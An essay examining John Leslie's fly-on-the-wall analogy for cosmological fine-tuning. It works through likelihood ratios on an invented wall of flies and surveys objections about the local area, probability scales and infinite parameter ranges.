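# Leslie's fly on the wall: local fine-tuning and observer selection

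## What does the story say, and what was it meant to show?

The fly on the wall is a thought experiment about probability and cosmology that the philosopher John Leslie published in *Universes* (1989). One fly, or a tiny group of flies, is on a wall with a largish empty area all round. A bullet hits the fly. Leslie thinks that someone who comes upon this could conclude fairly confidently that "many bullets are hitting the wall and/or a marksman fired this particular bullet". They need not first check whether other parts of the wall are thick with flies.

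Each piece of the story has a counterpart in cosmology. The wall is a parameter space, the set of all imaginable combinations of values for the constants of physics and the universe's starting conditions. Each point on it is a possible universe. The fly is a small region where life could arise, and our universe lies inside it. When a bullet hits a point, a universe with those values comes to exist. The marksman is God, or anything else that might have picked the values because they permit life, and a hail of bullets is a large number of actual universes. The most important part is the empty area round the fly, which Leslie calls "the local area". It contains the possible universes that share our basic laws but differ in force strengths, particle masses, early expansion speed and so on. He argues that almost none of these could contain life.

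### Fine-tuning and the two explanations

A universe is fine-tuned for life, in Leslie's sense, if small changes to its constants or starting conditions would have ruled life out. The phrase does not imply a tuner. Leslie collected dozens of examples from the physics of the day. One of the best known concerns the strong nuclear force, which holds the nuclei of atoms together. On his 1989 figures, strengthening it by about 2 per cent would either stop protons from forming or bind them into pairs. If they bound into pairs, stars would burn some billion billion times faster than the sun. Weakening the force by about 5 per cent would break up the deuteron, a proton joined to a neutron, which stars need to build heavier elements.

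Those margins now look too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fine-Tuning* puts the upper limit about 50 per cent above the actual value, beyond which almost all hydrogen would have burned in the very early universe, and the lower limit about as far below it. It gives a much tighter limit only for the production of both carbon and oxygen in quantity inside stars. Leslie's figure for the weak nuclear force has held up better. He thought it a safe bet that a force ten times weaker would have left a universe mainly of helium, without the hydrogen that long-lived stars burn, and the entry still gives a factor of about ten. It also reports the physicist Fred Adams's view that the habitable range of the constants is quite considerable.

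Leslie expected some of this. He wrote that some of the claimed facts were no doubt mistakes, and that fine-tuning could still be impressive if as much as a thousandth of the range under consideration permitted life. So the life-permitting region, which the fly represents, may be much larger than he supposed without undermining the story, provided most of the values around it rule out life.

Either design or a multiverse could account for the hit. On the design hypothesis, something selected our universe's properties because they permit life. Leslie favours an unusual version in which God is an ethical requirement that a good universe should exist, rather than a person, and this requirement somehow brings such a universe about. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who called the book superb in his review *Leslie, UNIVERSES* (1993), could not make sense of this part of it, but the fly story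 does not depend on it. On the multiverse hypothesis, very many universes with varied properties exist, so it is no surprise that a few of them permit life. Both hypotheses compete with the single-shot hypothesis, on which there is one universe and chance fixed its constants.

Leslie uses "and/or" in his conclusion deliberately, because God might have made many universes and so both explanations can be true. Leslie grants that none of his stories supports God without also supporting many universes. He sees nothing odd in evidence that supports two explanations. If Bob finds his treasure chest empty on an island he shares only with Mike and Jim, the empty chest is equally good evidence against each of them.

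The multiverse hypothesis may make it likely that life arises in some universe, but it doesn't by itself explain why life arises in ours. For this Leslie appeals to an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed. If there are ninety-seven trillion universes and all but three exclude life, living beings will only ever see those three. He illustrates the effect with a fish 23.2576 inches long, pulled out of a cloudy lake. Its length seems to need no explanation until the angler discovers that the tackle can take only fish of that length, give or take one part in a million. Then it is reasonable to think either that the lake holds fish of very many lengths or that somebody who wanted the angler to have supper put this one there. The first explanation works only if the other fish are real, since merely possible fish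 would not help explain the catch.

The fly story contains no observer selection effect. A person in front of the wall could have watched a bullet hit bare plaster, but nobody could have observed our universe if it had turned out lifeless. Leslie introduces selection through the fish story and others near it, and uses the fly story to make a narrower point.

### The objection

Leslie's story of the fly on the wall is meant to answer an objection to the claim that life-permitting universes are rare. To make that claim, one apparently has to know something about all the possible universes, and nobody can inspect them all, even in thought or on a computer screen. Leslie agrees that it would be silly to think anyone could.

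Van Inwagen explains well why the complaint has force. There may be possible laws of nature so different from ours that we can't imagine them. For all anyone can tell, almost every possible universe has laws like that, and almost all of those universes permit life. So nobody is in a position to assert the premise that only a minuscule share of possible universes permit life.

Leslie replies by doing without that premise. Physicists can say with some confidence what would follow if gravity were a little stronger and the equations stayed the same, but they can say nothing about equations nobody has thought of. The argument should therefore keep to the universes near ours, where, as he puts it, scientific arguments can "get a grip". He uses the story to persuade the reader that this restriction does not weaken the argument. In the story, the shot is remarkable because the wall close to the fly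 is bare, and a crowd of flies at the far end would not make it less so. Van Inwagen was "pretty sure" that nobody else had made the point.

Leslie concedes a lot in this reply. Later in the book he says that, for all he knows or cares, life might depend on no delicate balance in almost all the possible universes that contain it. In the terms of the story, most of the flies on the wall may live in dense swarms. He even corrects an ally, the physicist and theologian John Polkinghorne, on this point. Polkinghorne had defined the anthropic principle as the collection of findings showing that a universe able to evolve anything as complicated as human beings must have delicately balanced forces. (The principle is more usually the reminder that observers can find themselves only where observers can exist.) Leslie objected that Polkinghorne's definition covers absolutely any universe, when a claim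 about the local area would be enough.

Leslie also uses the wall to ask whether life is a special target. Suppose wasps, bees, beetles and moths, all equally interesting, are swarming round the fly, so that almost any bullet would have hit something. Few possible universes contain particles with a mass of exactly 493.67 MeV (a unit physicists use for the masses of particles), but nobody thinks that this calls for God or a multiverse. Leslie thinks life is different because a thing needs explaining when a tidy explanation for it is in view. A silk merchant displaying a robe must have his thumb somewhere, but one notices when the thumb is covering a hole. Life has two tidy explanations: a benevolent maker might want it, and without it nobody would be observing anything. The emptiness of the patch around the fly doesn't show that life needs explaining, so it won't persuade a reader who sees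 nothing special in life.

### Uncle Harry, and a blunder

The conclusion about marksmen and bullets holds only "with appropriate background assumptions", and Leslie gives an example in which it fails. If we knew that short-sighted, frugal Uncle Harry was the only person shooting, we would have to attribute the hit to luck, however bare the wall, because he is too short-sighted to be a marksman and too frugal to fire many bullets.

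The cosmological equivalent would be knowing independently that only one universe exists and that nothing selected its constants. It is hard to see how anyone could know this. But Leslie also admits that there is no strong evidence for a multiverse apart from the fine-tuning itself, so the reader does not start out knowing that machine guns are common nearby either. How much the dead fly should then change anyone's mind has to be calculated, and Leslie does not attempt that here.

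Leslie uses the story to argue that, if there is only one fly locally, the theory that Uncle Harry fired just once gains no support from the mere fact that the wall is crawling with flies. He does not offer it as proof that the marksman-or-many-bullets theory is "undeniably superior". Someone who finds God and a multiverse equally incredible could accept Leslie's argument and go on believing in a single lucky shot, but could not cite the distant flies as a reason. In the book as a whole, Leslie does argue for the bolder conclusion that we seem forced towards God or many universes, but he needs the physics and the other stories to support it.

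In the same section Leslie corrects his earlier tellings of the story, in which he had sometimes said that the alternative to a marksman was many bullets hitting the wall *near the fly*. He calls this "a blunder". If the wall has many solitary flies, each in the middle of its own empty area, there could be a good chance of a bullet hitting one of them so long as many bullets are hitting the wall, wherever they land.

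Suppose the wall is divided into a thousand equal patches, each with one fly that covers a thousandth of the patch. A single random bullet has one chance in a thousand of hitting any fly at all. If a thousand bullets are fired at random across the wall, the chance that at least one fly is hit rises to about 63 per cent. But each patch receives only one bullet on average, and the patch around a dead fly will typically contain about one bullet besides the one that killed it. Putting a thousand bullets into every patch would take a million shots. So a dead fly may be a reason to believe that many bullets were fired without being a reason to believe that many landed nearby.

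In cosmology, the correction weakens what a believer in the multiverse can infer from fine-tuning. If there is no God, fine-tuning would support the existence of many universes of differing characters, without firmly justifying the conclusion that many have basic laws much like ours. Leslie thought it plausible that their laws would resemble ours, but he allowed that they might be very different.

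### Later versions

Leslie told the story again in *Anthropic Prediction* (1994), a paper on whether the anthropic principle can predict anything. There he responds to the physicist Heinz Pagels, who had complained that nobody can visit an imaginary universe and check it for life. Leslie answers that nobody can visit the Big Bang either, yet we can still judge that nothing was alive in it. The complaint would be a good objection to someone asking how unusual our universe is among all logically possible ones, but one need not ask that. This version keeps the correction, because the many bullets are hitting "the wall", with no suggestion that they cluster round the fly.

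The paper also allows that there may be more than one fly, perhaps a small group or "two or three small local-area groups". A change in gravity that seems fatal might be offset by strengthening or weakening electromagnetism, which would give a second combination of values at which life is possible. *Universes* had already allowed for this, citing work by the physicists Rozental, Novikov and Polnarev, who varied the two forces together and found a second tiny life-permitting window. Leslie suspected that further research might show this window to be an illusion, but his argument doesn't depend on that. It requires that flies cover very little of the local area, which could be true of several small flies as well as one.

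Other people's retellings have been less faithful. In one, a dart hits the only fly on a large wall, which leaves out the distant flies and so defeats the purpose of the story. Van Inwagen replaces the fly with an archery target. In his version, the world is full of targets, except for an area a mile across that has one target at its centre and one arrow, which is stuck in that target. He keeps the many distant targets but adds that the rest of the world is hidden from us.

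Aron Lucas's *Naturalism, Fine-Tuning, and Flies* (2015), an essay for the website Internet Infidels that criticises the design argument, takes this change further. It credits Leslie with a story set in a dark room, where a flashlight beam lights up a patch of wall with a fly in the middle, a shot is fired, and the observer infers that somebody aimed. Leslie's text has no darkness or beam. Those details are closer to the "illuminated region" in the philosopher Robin Collins's version of the argument. Lucas's version also leaves out Leslie's many bullets, so design is the only moral left.

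The darkness is the more misleading detail, because readers may treat the lit patch as a sample and guess from it what the rest of the wall is like. Lucas accordingly objects that we have no grounds for thinking the universes we can study are representative of those we cannot. That objection may be fair against an argument that relies on such a guess, but Leslie's observer makes no guess about the rest of the wall. He could switch on every light in the room, find the far end covered with flies, and reason exactly as before.

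## Why should an empty patch of wall be enough?

Leslie's observer is right to ignore the distant flies if he is asking how likely a random bullet was to hit the lone fly. But they can make an enormous difference if he is asking whether a marksman explains the hit better than a random bullet does, because a marksman could have aimed at one of them instead.

The second question can be answered with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on another. The University of Notre Dame's lecture slides, *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, give an example. A jar holds either 10 numbered balls or 1,000, and somebody draws ball number 3. That draw had a probability of 1 in 10 from the smaller jar and 1 in 1,000 from the larger, so the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 in favour of the smaller, even though neither jar made ball 3 likely. The philosopher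 Matthew Kotzen (2012) points out in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that a designer likewise need not have been especially likely to produce life, as long as mindless natural processes were less likely to.

Leslie prefers to talk about what is amazing and what needs explaining. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), that such talk is unnecessary. To show that a life-permitting universe is surprising and a universe of chaotic light is not, we already need the probabilities, and once we have them, we can compare the hypotheses directly.

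### One bullet and a million spots

Leslie gives no numbers for his wall, so the ones below are invented. The calculation does not come from him or his critics, though several critics have made parts of the argument in words.

Suppose the wall has 1,000,000 spots, each the size of a fly. The local area takes up 10,000 of them and has one fly on it. Another k flies sit elsewhere on the wall, where k is between 0 and 990,000. Somebody fires one bullet and hits the lone fly.

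A random bullet is equally likely to land on any spot, so its chance of hitting this fly was 1 in 1,000,000, whatever k is. Leslie gets this much right. The philosopher William Lane Craig relies on the same fact in *Fine Tuning and Different Laws of Nature* (2017) when he uses the story to defend the design argument.

Now suppose the shooter never misses, wants to hit a fly, and is equally likely to pick any of them. He hits the lone fly with probability 1/(k+1).

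| Flies elsewhere (k) | Random bullet hits the lone fly | Marksman hits the lone fly | Ratio in the marksman's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | certain | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 99 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 499,999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 2 to 1 |
| 990,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 990,001 | about 1.01 to 1 |

The marksman theory's advantage shrinks sharply even though the second column never changes. The cosmologist Luke Barnes gives the general reason in *A Reasonable Little Question* (2020). "All theory testing is theory comparison", he writes, and each theory has a total probability of one to divide among the possible outcomes. If the marksman had half a million flies to choose from, the theory that he aimed has to divide that probability among all of them, which leaves very little for this one.

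The result is the same whether the evidence is described as a hit on this particular fly or as a hit on some fly or other. If it is only that the bullet hit some fly, the marksman was certain to do that, and the random bullet had k+1 chances in 1,000,000. Both descriptions give the same ratio between the two probabilities, whatever k is. The distant flies raise the random bullet's probability under this description and lower the marksman's under the other.

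Distant flies can support the single-shot theory, although Leslie said they couldn't. A hit on an otherwise bare wall lengthens the odds against a lucky shot a millionfold, and learning that the rest of the wall is crowded reverses nearly all of that change. Leslie's claim does hold in one sense, since the ratio never drops below 1 and so the hit never favours a random bullet over this marksman. Later in *Universes* Leslie adds that whether the bullet hits a fly in a small isolated group is "very sensitive" to where the rifle points. That is true, but it doesn't determine how likely a marksman was to point it there.

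### The marksman's tastes

The marksman may care which fly he hits, contrary to the assumption so far. If he shoots only solitary flies, and this is the only one, he was certain to hit it, and the ratio is back at 1,000,000 to 1 however many flies swarm elsewhere. Even a small chance that he has this preference can raise the ratio a lot. On the wall with 499,999 distant flies, if there is 1 chance in 100 that he shoots only solitary flies, and he otherwise picks at random among all the flies, the ratio is about 10,000 to 1. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000,000, the ratio is 3 to 1, hardly better than if he always picked at random.

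A designer with the corresponding taste would want a life-permitting universe whose near neighbours are all lifeless. Two characters, Charles and Debbie, discuss this in Lewis's *Flies and Fine-tuning* (2015). Charles supposes that all the possible universes outside our locality are friendly to life, and says that ours still looks like a bullseye. Debbie answers that he has changed the subject. She says life is no longer surprising, because a universe picked at random would probably have it, and the odd thing is now the isolation. She can see, with reservations, why God would want life, but not why God would want a bullseye.

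Charles suggests that God might be leaving a sign. Debbie replies that theists disagree about how far God should reveal himself, and that if isolation is not otherwise evidence of God, it would work as a sign only for people who hadn't thought about it enough. Leslie's theology doesn't help Charles much, because Leslie thinks a cosmos too obviously made by God might be one "not of freedom but of puppetry", though he also doubts that God would choose worse laws just to stay hidden.

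The design hypothesis predicts nothing unless it includes some preference on the designer's part. The philosopher Paul Draper argues against Robin Collins that if the designer's aims are left unspecified, intelligent life is just as unlikely on design as on chance. Similarly, a marksman who might be aiming at any spot on the wall, including bare plaster, has 1 chance in 1,000,000 of hitting the lone fly. A random shot has the same chance, so the likelihood ratio of design to chance is 1 to 1, even if there are no other flies on the wall. Draper allows that theism does better, since a perfectly good God would have a reason to create intelligent life. That would give the marksman a reason to aim at flies, but it would take a separate argument to show that he prefers solitary ones.

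It also needs to be an argument that somebody could have given beforehand. Collins illustrates what goes wrong otherwise. He rolls a die many times, gets a long string of numbers, and considers the hypothesis that a demon wanted exactly that string. The hypothesis makes the string unsurprising, but the rolls don't seem to confirm it. He contrasts this with a case in which occultists had announced the demon's favourite number before he rolled. The hypothesis that God likes isolated universes, proposed because we turn out to live in one, seems to have the same problem as the demon hypothesis in the first case.

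The marksman might instead prefer the distant flies. Suppose there are 499,999 of them. If he is half as likely to pick the lone fly as any given one of the others, the hit favors neither the marksman nor the random bullet. If he is less likely than that to pick it, the hit is evidence for the random bullet. Barnes lists a familiar objection that raises a similar possibility about God: why would he set up a hurdle for life and then clear it, when he could have made a universe in which life was likely whatever the constants? A designer who preferred such a universe would be like a marksman who prefers the distant flies.

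### Confining the shot

We also recover Leslie's verdict if we assume that the bullet was going to land somewhere in the local area. A random bullet then had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the fly, and the marksman had only one fly to shoot at, so the ratio is 10,000 to 1 whatever the value of k.

That figure also appears in the table at k = 99, because 99 flies on the other 990,000 spots is one fly per 10,000 spots, the same density as in the patch. So looking only at the patch gives the right answer if the rest of the wall is equally sparse, but overstates the case for a marksman if the rest is more crowded.

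Taking the location of the hit as given exaggerates the case for the marksman, because it ignores evidence for the random bullet. With 499,999 distant flies, a random bullet had 1 chance in 100 of landing in the local area. The marksman had 1 chance in 500,000, because he would nearly always have aimed at one of the distant flies. The location by itself therefore favours the random bullet by 5,000 to 1. When that evidence is included, the marksman's advantage shrinks from 10,000 to 1 to just 2 to 1.

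We could reasonably ignore the rest of the wall if the rifle sat in a bracket that let it swing only across the bare patch. A designer would be limited in the same way if our basic laws were already in force and only the constants were left to choose. Craig comes close to assuming this in his answer to a reader who asked why we may leave out universes with other laws. He says that what happens under other laws is irrelevant to how probable life is in a universe with laws like ours. That is true, but it takes the laws as already settled. Most theists think that God settled them, and Leslie certainly does. The first thing Leslie's God does is make the universe obey a particular set of laws, and Leslie suggests that the "real fine tuning" might lie in God's very careful choice of a unified theory. A designer who chooses the laws can aim anywhere on the wall, so this reason for ignoring the rest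 of it doesn't apply.

Barnes also holds the laws fixed, but more cautiously. He calls the question about constants the Little Question and uses it as a workable substitute for the Big Question, which covers all the ways a physical universe could have been. He accepts that the substitute would be misleading if most of the other possibilities had life-friendly laws.

Collins defends the restriction by comparing it with medical research, in a passage quoted in Craig's *A Fatal Objection to the Fine-Tuning Argument?* (2023). Researchers may test vitamins on doctors and nurses, who are easy to keep track of, as long as they have no reason to think that doctors and nurses differ from other people in some relevant way. Craig adds that life-permitting values outside the range we can survey are "not relevant" even if they exist. Collins's defence doesn't support so broad a claim, because knowing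 that the distant wall was thick with flies would give us a reason to suspect bias. His defence works for an observer who can't see the rest of the wall, but not for the one Leslie wanted to defend, who can see it.

### Not being able to see

The observer who can't see the rest of the wall still has surprisingly strong evidence for a marksman. Suppose he gives equal credence to a wall with no other flies and a wall with 499,999 of them. If a marksman fired, the probability of a hit on the lone fly is the average of 1 and 1 in 500,000, or slightly over a half. For a random bullet it is 1 in 1,000,000. The ratio is therefore about 500,000 to 1, half what it would be if he knew there were no other flies. If the lights come on and show the other flies, it falls to 2 to 1.

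Even if he is much more pessimistic, and thinks there is only 1 chance in 100 that the rest of the wall is bare, the ratio is about 10,000 to 1. His case weakens when he is nearly certain that the rest of the wall is crowded with flies.

In his essay for Internet Infidels, Aron Lucas argues that the story persuades us only because we know from experience that flies rarely cover whole walls, and we have no such experience of universes. He is right that the story's force depends partly on beliefs about the unseen wall. But the observer needs only some appreciable credence that the rest of the wall is not crowded, not positive grounds for thinking the patch representative. Lucas could reply that in cosmology we have no basis for assigning even that credence. Then we can't take an average, and can say only that the ratio for a marksman who will take any fly lies between about 1 and 1,000,000.

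This kind of averaging suits the way philosophers now usually understand the probabilities in the argument. A bullet has a physical chance of landing in a particular spot, but the constants of nature may have no such chance of taking particular values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on the standard view of physical possibility, other values are impossible. Many recent accounts therefore use epistemic probability, meaning what it would be rational to expect if we set aside our knowledge that life exists. (Whether parameter space has a well-defined size is a separate difficulty.) The same calculation can include uncertainty about which laws permit life. The philosophers Chris Dorst and Kevin Dorst reach a similar conclusion about a different uncertainty. They think we should be unsure whether an ideal reasoner would treat fine-tuning as evidence for design, and that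 someone who is unsure should still become more confident of design.

However, on the even split above, anyone who concludes that a marksman fired should also conclude, at 500,000 to 1, that the rest of the wall is bare, since on a crowded wall he would almost certainly have shot something else. So anyone who believes in a designer who would accept any life-permitting universe should expect such universes to be rare under other laws too. Barnes thinks the evidence so far supports this. Physicists have tried out some other laws, and he says that none of them permits life without fine-tuning of its constants or its form. For instance, classical electromagnetism without quantum mechanics allows no stable atoms. He admits that these attempts have been limited and unsystematic. Leslie said he neither knew nor cared whether life is delicately balanced elsewhere. He doesn't need to know, but he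 should care unless his designer prefers life-permitting universes that have no others nearby.

### From a ratio to a verdict

None of these ratios is the probability that a marksman fired. To find that, we have to multiply the ratio by the odds we gave him before the shot. Suppose we thought a marksman 1,000 times less likely than somebody firing at random. After the hit, the marksman is 1,000 times more likely than the random shooter if we know the wall is otherwise bare, but still 500 times less likely if it has 499,999 other flies on it.

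Van Inwagen tells a story with almost the same numbers as the bare wall. You must draw one straw from a bundle of 1,048,576, and unless it is the shortest you die at once. You draw the shortest. Van Inwagen says the only reasonable conclusion is that somebody rigged the draw in your favour. The philosophers Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson objected that this depends on how likely it was beforehand that anyone could and would rig it. Bostrom defends van Inwagen on other points but grants this one. Carlson and Olsson also imagine learning that you drew the right straw only because you had drunk exactly two pints of Guinness the night before. Hardly anybody would then believe in a secret benefactor. Bostrom thinks this is because it is so hard to see how a benefactor could have foreseen the effect of the beer. He adds that this doubt doesn't carry over to a cosmic designer, whom people usually credit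 with superhuman foresight.

Defenders of the design argument mostly accept that they need a starting probability. John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs, in a passage on the University of Notre Dame slides, conclude that theism is much more likely than atheism only after assuming that theism was not "fantastically unlikely to begin with". Collins tries to do without a starting probability, so he claims less. In his exchange with Draper on the Internet Infidels site, he says that fine-tuning and the other features he cites are significant evidence for theism over a single undesigned universe, but do not show that theism is likely to be true. Kenneth Himma (2002), in *Prior probabilities and confirmation theory*, objects to versions of the argument that accept a hypothesis just because it makes the evidence more likely, and says that there are straightforward counterexamples. Uncle Harry could serve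 as one. A marksman was far more likely than Harry to hit the lone fly, but if only Harry was shooting, Harry must have hit it.

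## What counts as the local area, and is it empty?

The invented wall had a million fly-sized spots, so nobody could dispute how empty it was, but parameter space does not come divided into spots. In *There is no adequate definition of 'fine-tuned for life'*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2000) considers three definitions of the phrase, including one of Leslie's that uses conditional probability. He concludes that fine-tuning does not justify inferring something beyond the cosmos on any of these definitions.

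In an essay for Internet Infidels, Aron Lucas quotes Manson's objection that the fly story works only because Leslie "illicitly imports a perspective". We know how big people and flies are, so we know how big the bare area around a fly must be to count as "largish". We have no such sense of scale for sets of physical constants, so it isn't obvious whether a universe with a nuclear force 10 per cent stronger is close to ours or far from it.

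### Two scales for one force

Leslie does offer the strengths of the forces themselves as a scale. By his rough figures, the strong nuclear force is 100 times stronger than electromagnetism, which is 10,000 times stronger than the weak nuclear force, which is 10^31 times stronger than gravity. He says that with strengths spread so widely, we can be impressed even if one of them only has to be right to within a factor of ten.

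Suppose, for example, that life requires the weak force to be between a tenth and ten times its actual strength. On an ordinary scale running from zero up to the strong force, this window takes up about 1 part in 100,000. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same length, there are 37 such increases from gravity to the strong force and the window covers two of them, or about 1 part in 18. A marksman certain to hit the window would have an advantage over a random shot of 100,000 to 1 on the first scale and 18 to 1 on the second, even though the physics is the same. Leslie's example of impressive fine-tuning was a life-permitting thousandth of the range. The weak force's window is far smaller than that on the ordinary scale but far larger on the logarithmic one.

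Leslie anticipated a version of this problem. He grants that we may have drawn our graphs on the wrong kind of scale, and that on the right one the life-permitting window would fill most of the field. In reply, he imagines that the words MADE BY GOD are found in granite all over the world, at regular intervals in the crystal patterns. God might have put them there, or visitors from Alpha Centauri might have done it as a joke. A philosopher then proposes that the only "really possible" laws of nature are ones that make granite carry those words, so there is nothing to explain.

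Leslie calls this "ingeniously idiotic". Once the words have been found, it is no longer attractive to suppose that only one pattern of granite was possible, though it might have been before, because blind necessity has no tendency to write messages and somebody with a message does. He also imagines an urn that you know holds two balls. You draw a ball and put it back a hundred times, and get red every time. If one ball were blue, the chance of that run would be about 1 in a million trillion trillion. You would conclude that both balls are red, even though a blue ball may have been extremely likely beforehand.

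This is a good answer to somebody who chooses a scale afterwards to make life inevitable, but Manson can instead say that no scale is the right one, including Leslie's. The two stories don't answer that objection because each supplies a definite set of possibilities, which the constants of nature lack. The message is one of about five trillion possible nine-letter strings, and the urn has two balls that we are equally likely to draw.

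### A wall with no edge

The scale matters even more if the range has no upper end. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, point out that the strength of the strong force and the speed of light have no logical maximum. Suppose we see no reason to favour some values over others, so we give equal stretches of the range equal probability. An endless range contains infinitely many stretches one unit long. The normalisation problem is that their probabilities must add up to one, but they add up to infinity if each is above zero, however small, and to zero if each is zero.

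Leslie had dismissed a worry about infinity by observing that a bull's-eye contains infinitely many points and is no easier to hit for that. McGrew and colleagues reply that a dartboard has a finite area, so we can compare the bull's-eye with the rest. We also know from long experience of darts that an unskilled thrower is about as likely to hit one patch as another of the same size. We have no such finite area or experience for universes, and Leslie's "thousandth of the range" makes no sense if the range is infinite.

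We could give up equal probabilities instead. If the first stretch gets a half, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, the total is one. But infinitely many other assignments also add up to one. Some put nearly all the probability where life is possible and others put almost none there, so we would need a reason to choose between them.

McGrew and colleagues object that treating any finite window in an infinite range as maximally improbable, whether or not the probabilities can be made to add up, proves too much. A window billions of orders of magnitude wide would be just as improbable as a narrow one, yet hardly anyone would be amazed to find life in a universe that allowed it across so wide a range. Alexander Pruss (2005), in *Fine- and coarse-tuning, normalizability, and probabilistic reasoning*, accepts this consequence and defends the "coarse-tuning" argument, on which a life-permitting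 constant would be remarkable even if it only had to lie between 0.001 and 10,000,000. He also challenges countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of separate outcomes is the sum of their individual probabilities. Without that rule, every finite stretch can have probability zero while the whole range has probability one.

Robin Collins argues that we should take coarse-tuning seriously because the case for design gets stronger as the comparison range widens, and it would be strange if it lost all its force once the range became infinite. Craig reports this argument with approval. I agree that this would be strange, but accepting coarse-tuning makes most of the physics irrelevant to the argument. If any finite window is improbable enough, it no longer matters whether small changes to the constants would rule out life, and the life-permitting window, which is the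 fly in Leslie's analogy, could be any finite size.

McGrew and colleagues treat the fly story as an important attempt to rescue the fine-tuning argument, and they consider two uses for it. The first is as a possible reason to ignore universes with new kinds of parameter, such as a repulsive force between photons. They think Leslie meant this, and they are willing to accept it. The second is to make the range of possible constants finite, which the story doesn't do. Leslie's local area consists of the possible universes that share our basic laws, and if logic is the only limit, the constants in those laws can still be as large as you like, so the empty area around the fly is infinite.

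The other use is to limit the values of the constants we already have. This gives a finite area, so the probabilities add up to 1, but they depend on where we draw the boundary. Suppose life needs a window one unit wide. If we draw the boundary at 1,000 units, a random shot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the window, and if we draw it at 1,000,000, the chance is 1 in 1,000,000. McGrew and colleagues accept that we have a good practical reason to discuss only the universes we are qualified to discuss, but they say nobody has given a convincing reason to think that the resulting probability should guide our beliefs.

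Physics may supply a boundary. Roberto Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, cites Luke Barnes's proposal to stop at the Planck scale, the enormous energy at which physicists expect to need a quantum theory of gravity. The standard theories are mathematically well defined only up to that limit. This is much better than a boundary set by rough judgment, because nobody chose the Planck scale with life in mind, and atheists and theists can both use it. But the possibilities may extend beyond the point where our equations stop working. We must also still choose between an ordinary scale and a logarithmic one.

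Some defenders think all this is fussy, because any probability distribution that makes our universe unsurprising is plainly unreasonable. McGrew and colleagues reply that reasonable people disagree about which distributions are reasonable, and that an argument resting on such intuitions has no more than "devotional significance". That seems too harsh, since Fumagalli points out that similar problems affect much respectable work in cosmology and statistical mechanics, and that theory and evidence can rule out many distributions even when they don't single one out. These points are a reason to keep the argument, but not to trust any particular figure for how improbable life was.

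### Lighting part of the wall

Collins takes the local area to be the values for which physicists can work out whether life would be possible. He calls these values "epistemically illuminated" and compares the life-permitting values with them. In his version of the story, only the region around the target is lit. He thinks it is intuitively clear that a hit on a tiny target in that region confirms that somebody aimed, even though we know nothing about the part in darkness.

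He has good reason to limit the local area. Collins says that if the strong nuclear force were multiplied by a number with a thousand zeros, some new physics might take over, with almost inconceivable effects that made complex life possible. We therefore can't rule out life at such strengths by naively applying present physics, which implies that no atomic nucleus could survive.

The lit region depends on how much we know, which causes a problem. *Robin Collins' restricted principle of indifference* (2011), a blog post, describes a scenario in which our knowledge keeps growing, so the lit range keeps expanding while the life-permitting range stays the same. On Collins's rule, the case for aiming would then grow without limit.

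The ratio should grow somewhat when we learn that more of the wall is bare, but Collins's rule exaggerates the increase. In the invented example, an observer who can see only the 10,000 spots around the fly gets a ratio of 10,000 to 1 from the rule. If the lights come on and the whole wall is bare, the ratio jumps to 1,000,000 to 1, a hundredfold increase. An observer who had started by giving even odds to a bare wall and a half-covered one would already have put the ratio at about 500,000 to 1, and the same discovery would only double it. The increase is smaller because this observer had allowed for the dark part of the wall, which Collins's rule leaves out. Collins partly concedes this, saying that it is unclear how much weight to give to probabilities calculated from a single comparison class and that we cannot simply adopt them as our degrees of belief.

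Lucas objects that we have experience of walls and flies but not of universes. This objection applies to Collins's version too, and Lucas extends it to the vitamin trials on doctors and nurses. We trust those trials because doctors and nurses share their ancestry and physiology with everyone else, but we know of nothing that universes with our laws share with all other universes.

That is a good reason not to treat the lit region as a fair sample. But lack of experience is not evidence that the rest of the wall is crowded. Unless the observer in the dark was nearly certain that it was crowded, he had strong evidence for a marksman.

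Lucas's second argument is worse. There are infinitely many possible universes, so any sample of them is an infinitesimal share of the total, and he thinks researchers prefer large samples because they come closer to the size of the whole population. But a random sample's error depends almost entirely on its size, not on the share of the population it covers, so a random poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country of 300 million as for a city of 300,000. The sample of universes is a problem because it isn't random. Physicists study universes with our laws because those are the equations they have, as Lucas also points out.

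### Other flies in the patch

Leslie's argument requires the local area to be nearly empty. The usual evidence for this comes from changing one constant at a time and holding the rest fixed, which can make the area look emptier than it is. Suppose there are two constants, each able to take any value from 0 to 1, and life requires them to be equal to within 1 per cent. The life-permitting universes then form a thin strip running between opposite corners of the square of possible values, and they take up about a hundredth of it. But someone who started from a universe where both constants are 0.5 and tested them separately would find that changing either by more than 1 per cent is fatal. They would see two windows, each covering a hundredth of the range, and might conclude that a random universe has 1 chance in 10,000 of permitting life.

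Real constants can be linked in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the difference between the masses of the two lightest quarks, which make up protons and neutrons, seems fine-tuned partly in relation to the strength of the weak force. McGrew and colleagues mention that a life-friendly "foam" might be spread through parameter space, which they say would weaken the argument by adding to the universes where life is possible. If the life-permitting values formed a strip across the whole wall, Leslie's picture of a single isolated fly would be wrong, but his argument could survive because most of the wall could still be empty.

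Leslie's fly, the life-permitting region around our universe's values, may also be larger than he thought. In *Stars in Other Universes* (2008), the physicist Fred Adams varied the strengths of gravity and electromagnetism and the rate of nuclear reactions, and found that about a quarter of the parameter space he examined allowed stars powered by sustained fusion. If life needed only stars, a hit would favour a marksman over a random shot by only 4 to 1. But life needs much more than stars, and Adams plotted his results on logarithmic scales, which make the region look much larger than linear scales would. Fumagalli reports that Adams's 2019 survey found some cases of fine-tuning numerically less impressive than earlier work had suggested, and also found combinations of values that would suit life better than ours do.

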